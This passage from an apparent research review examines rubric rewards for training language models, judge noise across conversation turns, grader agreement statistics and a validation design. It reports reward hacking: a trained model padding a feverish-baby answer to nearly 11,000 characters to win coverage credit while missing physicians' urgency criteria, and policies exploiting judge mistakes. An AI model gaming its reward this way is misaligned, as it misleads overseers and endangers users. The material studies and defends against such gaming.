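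*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and attributes much of it to the weighted sum. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with such a sum raised its HealthBench score on case-specific criteria, which the paper calls coverage, from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is measured with physician-written criteria left out of the training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

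Before training began, the researchers measured the incentive by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculating the reward. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

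$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $I_k$ is a group, $w_k$ its total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has five equal criteria. Three concern urgency: sending a very young baby to a doctor, naming warning signs and giving a temperature threshold. The other two concern fluids and light clothing. With a weighted sum, an answer that meets every criterion except the referral scores 0.8, while one that meets only the three urgency criteria scores 0.6. Grouping the criteria by topic lowers the first score to 0.4 and leaves the second at 0.6.

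The medical results are averages over three training runs, with a test judge from a different family than the training judge:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
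| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Changing how the criteria combine recovers up to 11 of the 28 lost points, while shorter answers or heavier weights recover about one at most. Partial credit and a single overall mark do about as well as a strict joint requirement. Every version remains far below the original model on appropriateness, so the weighted sum explains only part of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics omit important faults, may explain some of the rest. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can still raise the total, and its answers are more than three times as long as the original model's.

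The study also shows that a judge without a rubric cannot settle such disputes alone. In science, two such judges compared the original model with the one trained on a weighted sum and reached opposite results. Among the pairs where each judge had a stable preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original model in 1.2% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90.3%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested only single answers and leaves clinical conversations, where clarifying questions are essential, for later work. Scoring more turns together would give easy criteria more chances to outweigh a critical one. If the reward averages ten turns with ten equal criteria each, a missed referral lowers it by 0.01, while meeting two easy criteria in later turns adds 0.02. A designer could group criteria across turns, for example by requiring both a question about the baby's age and the right referral. But the model would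 then get no reward for the question until it had also given the referral.

### How judge noise adds up

Even a judge with no systematic bias makes random errors. Suppose its score on each criterion has an independent error with standard deviation $\tau$. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the weighted average for one answer then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

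$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. With ten equally weighted criteria, it is 10, and if $\tau = 0.3$, the score has an error of $0.3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.095$. If one criterion has weight 10 and the other nine have weight 1, the effective number falls to 3.3 and the error rises to about 0.165. Giving a critical criterion more weight therefore makes the score depend more on a single verdict.

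The formula covers one turn. For $T$ turns, let $e_t$ be the error in the score of turn $t$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two turns. The variance of the sum contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\right) = \sigma^2\left[T + T(T-1)\rho\right].$$

With ten turns and an error of 0.095 per turn, this gives:

| Correlation between turns | Error of the summed score | Error of the average score |
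|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Averaging scores over ten turns is much more accurate than scoring one turn if the errors are independent, but no better if they are fully correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the error of the average cannot fall below $0.095 \times \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.052$, however long the conversation is.

Summing and averaging the turn scores are equivalent for GRPO when every attempt has the same number of turns, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Correlation between the judge's errors across turns does matter. For example, two attempts might differ by 0.1 in true average quality, with normally distributed errors that are independent between the attempts. The judge would then rank them in the wrong order about 1% of the time if its errors were independent across turns, and about 23% of the time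 if they were fully correlated.

Errors that affect every conversation in a group equally do no harm. If the judge scores them all 0.1 too high, the group mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Errors do damage when they persist through one conversation but differ between conversations in the same group.

Averaging also doesn't help assign credit to a single turn. If one turn out of ten improves by 0.1, the average rises by only 0.01, while the difference between two averages has an error of at least 0.042. Comparing the two versions of that turn directly keeps the full difference of 0.1, but the error is 0.134.

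### Why errors repeat within a conversation

A judge's errors within one conversation are likely to be correlated because the judge reads much of the same text at every turn. If it misreads the user's second message, it may misjudge each reply that depends on that message. A good early reply can also make later ones look better. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) guards against a similar effect between criteria by having the judges assess each criterion separately.

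The policy's habits can also cause grading mistakes to be correlated across turns. A model that tends to imply its advice instead of stating it can receive the same mistaken credit at every turn. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the mix of mistakes hardly changed between judges, subjects or stages of training. This suggests that particular kinds of criteria tend to lead to particular mistakes, so a criterion that applies to every turn may produce the same mistake each time.

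An overly polite simulated user can add to the problem, since it may signal success at every turn. Multi-step reward hacking would also link the scores of early and later turns. The correlation between them would then grow during training, so measuring it on the original model would underestimate it.

These are reasons to expect a positive correlation, but they don't show how large it is. Mahmoud and colleagues scored single answers, so $\rho$ can't be estimated from their data. A researcher could estimate it by having people score every turn, subtracting their scores from the judge's to get the judge's errors, and correlating those errors across turns of the same conversation.

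### What agreement studies measure

Researchers often report agreement between graders as kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Suppose two graders agree on 90% of cases. If each says "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each says "yes" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is about 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two graders, and weighted kappa counts near misses on a scale as partial agreement.

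Four studies apply such measures to conversations, but they compare different things. Gosai and colleagues compared six judges with people on 1,712 criteria for the last reply in a conversation. Ye and colleagues compared three judges with one another on the last reply in Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In *ES-MemEval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate whole emotional-support conversations from 1 to 5 and checked 30 examples from each of two systems against human ratings. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people label each reply a model proposed as the next turn of a professionally written conversation.

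| Study | Who was compared | What they scored | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosai and colleagues | Best judge and people | Criteria for the last reply | 0.87 |
| Ye and colleagues | Three judges | Criteria for the last reply | 0.835 |
| Chen and colleagues | Judge and people | Whole conversations | 0.57 and 0.19 |
| Subasic and colleagues | People with one another | One reply at a time | 0.33 |

The figure from Gosai and colleagues is good evidence that a judge can apply specific criteria to the last reply in a conversation, since even the weakest of their six judges reached 0.765. But the conversation histories were fixed, and the people who wrote the criteria had broken each ideal reply into simple yes-or-no statements.

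The 0.835 that Ye and colleagues report was calculated from 77,481 decisions, but it measures how often the three judges agree with each other, not with people. If all three mistook an implied statement for an explicit one, they would agree and all be wrong. The result still supports using these judges to rank models, because all three ranked the 22 tested configurations in almost the same order, even though one judge was 3 to 4 points more lenient than the others.

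The low kappa values in *ES-MemEval* make the judge's agreement with people look worse than it is. People gave most of the conversations top ratings. This ceiling effect makes chance agreement high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. The judge's ratings matched the human ratings exactly in 86.7% of cases for the system with a kappa of 0.19, but in only 70% for the system with a kappa of 0.57. The sample shows that the judge recognises conversations that people rate highly, but it contains too few poor ones to show whether the judge would recognise those.

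In that study, GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. When it was also the assistant and had access to the user's earlier sessions, it gave its own conversations an average of 5.00 for memory, personalization and emotional support. Identical top ratings would also give GRPO nothing to learn from.

Scoring individual turns is harder even for people. Clinicians in DistressBench agreed far less on individual turns than on the final one, and all five annotators in the study by Subasic and colleagues agreed on only about a quarter of the cases. When single language-model judges scored the same replies as those annotators, their scores correlated with the human labels for content at 0.23 to 0.40. This gap may partly be due to a difference in the task, since the annotators compared each reply with a professional writer's version and the judges had no reference. The judges did better on replies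 where the annotators agreed.

None of these figures measures how much a turn contributed to the result. An annotator can tell whether a search query is reasonable, but not whether the agent would have found the answer without it, so a judge could agree perfectly with annotators on the quality of every turn and still assign credit badly.

### Agreement before and after training

In all four studies, the judges scored ordinary models, not a model trained to maximize the judges' scores. Such training reinforces outputs that score highly, including those that the judge overrates. These may be rare in an ordinary model's output, so testing the judge before training can miss them.

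In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, two judges that agreed with medical experts at similar rates differed much more in how reliably they gave credit during training. The experts and judges were compared on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on "pass" and "fail" verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. By the end of medical training, the panel rejected 65% of the new credits from GPT-4o-mini and no more than 21% of those from GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who saw only the macro-F1 scores might have decided that GPT-OSS-120B was not worth the extra expense.

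The panel's three members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same medical test, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel may also be wrong when it rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave. The expert labels can't be used to check which is right, because they cover different prompts, with answers from models that had not trained against any of these judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the policy write ten answers to a question with the rubric in view, then calculate how probable the policy would be to give those answers without it. A rising probability means the policy increasingly answers as though it had read the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Developers could use the measure to decide when to stop training,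 but it can't reveal a fault that the rubric omits, because it relies on the same rubric.

### A validation design

A convincing validation would compare two versions of the same policy, one trained with rubric scores for its turns and the other with only a final score, using at least three training seeds for each. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between ProRubric and the weighted sum on GPQA Diamond was −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6 points in three pairs of runs, so the third pair alone would have suggested a clear improvement.

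At several checkpoints, a judge from another model family would score the same conversations as the training judge, using the same rubric. A growing gap between their scores would suggest that the policy is exploiting the training judge's mistakes. At least two judges would also compare whole conversations from the trained and original models without a rubric, to look for faults the rubric leaves out.

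People would then label conversations from both the original and the trained model, without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge scored them. They would apply the criteria to individual turns and separately rate each whole conversation. Labels for both models are needed to tell whether training made the judge less accurate.

With 100 conversations of five turns, this gives 500 sets of turn labels for each model, but labels from the same conversation are not independent. If their correlation is 0.3, the 500 are worth about

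$$\frac{500}{1 + 4 \times 0.3} \approx 227$$

independent ones. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the margin of error is then about 5 points instead of 3.5. It is therefore better to label more conversations than more turns from the same ones. Part of the sample should be random. Another part, analysed separately, should consist of turns on which the two judges disagree, because that is where exploited mistakes are most likely to appear.

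Replaying an interaction with one turn replaced by a neutral one would test whether the turn scores reflect real contributions. The test needs a measure of success that does not depend on the training judge, such as a programmatic check or a human rating. If the turn scores are valid, replacing a high-scoring turn should reduce success more than replacing a low-scoring one.

Replays are noisy, so judging a single turn takes many of them. With 16 continuations of each version and a success rate near 50%, the difference in success rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Averaging over 100 turns reduces the error to about 1.8 points, which is enough to compare high-scoring turns with low-scoring ones as groups. In conversations, some replays should involve real people, because a simulated user may react to the replaced turn in ways that people would not.

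Published studies of rubric rewards over several turns have taken some of these steps. AskBench compared different judges' scores for individual turns. CARE tested its trained model with two judges and had people compare single replies, but not whole conversations. Dr.Credit trained a control with only the final reward and mostly used other judges for testing. It included no human checks or replays of the turn credits and did not report repeated training runs.
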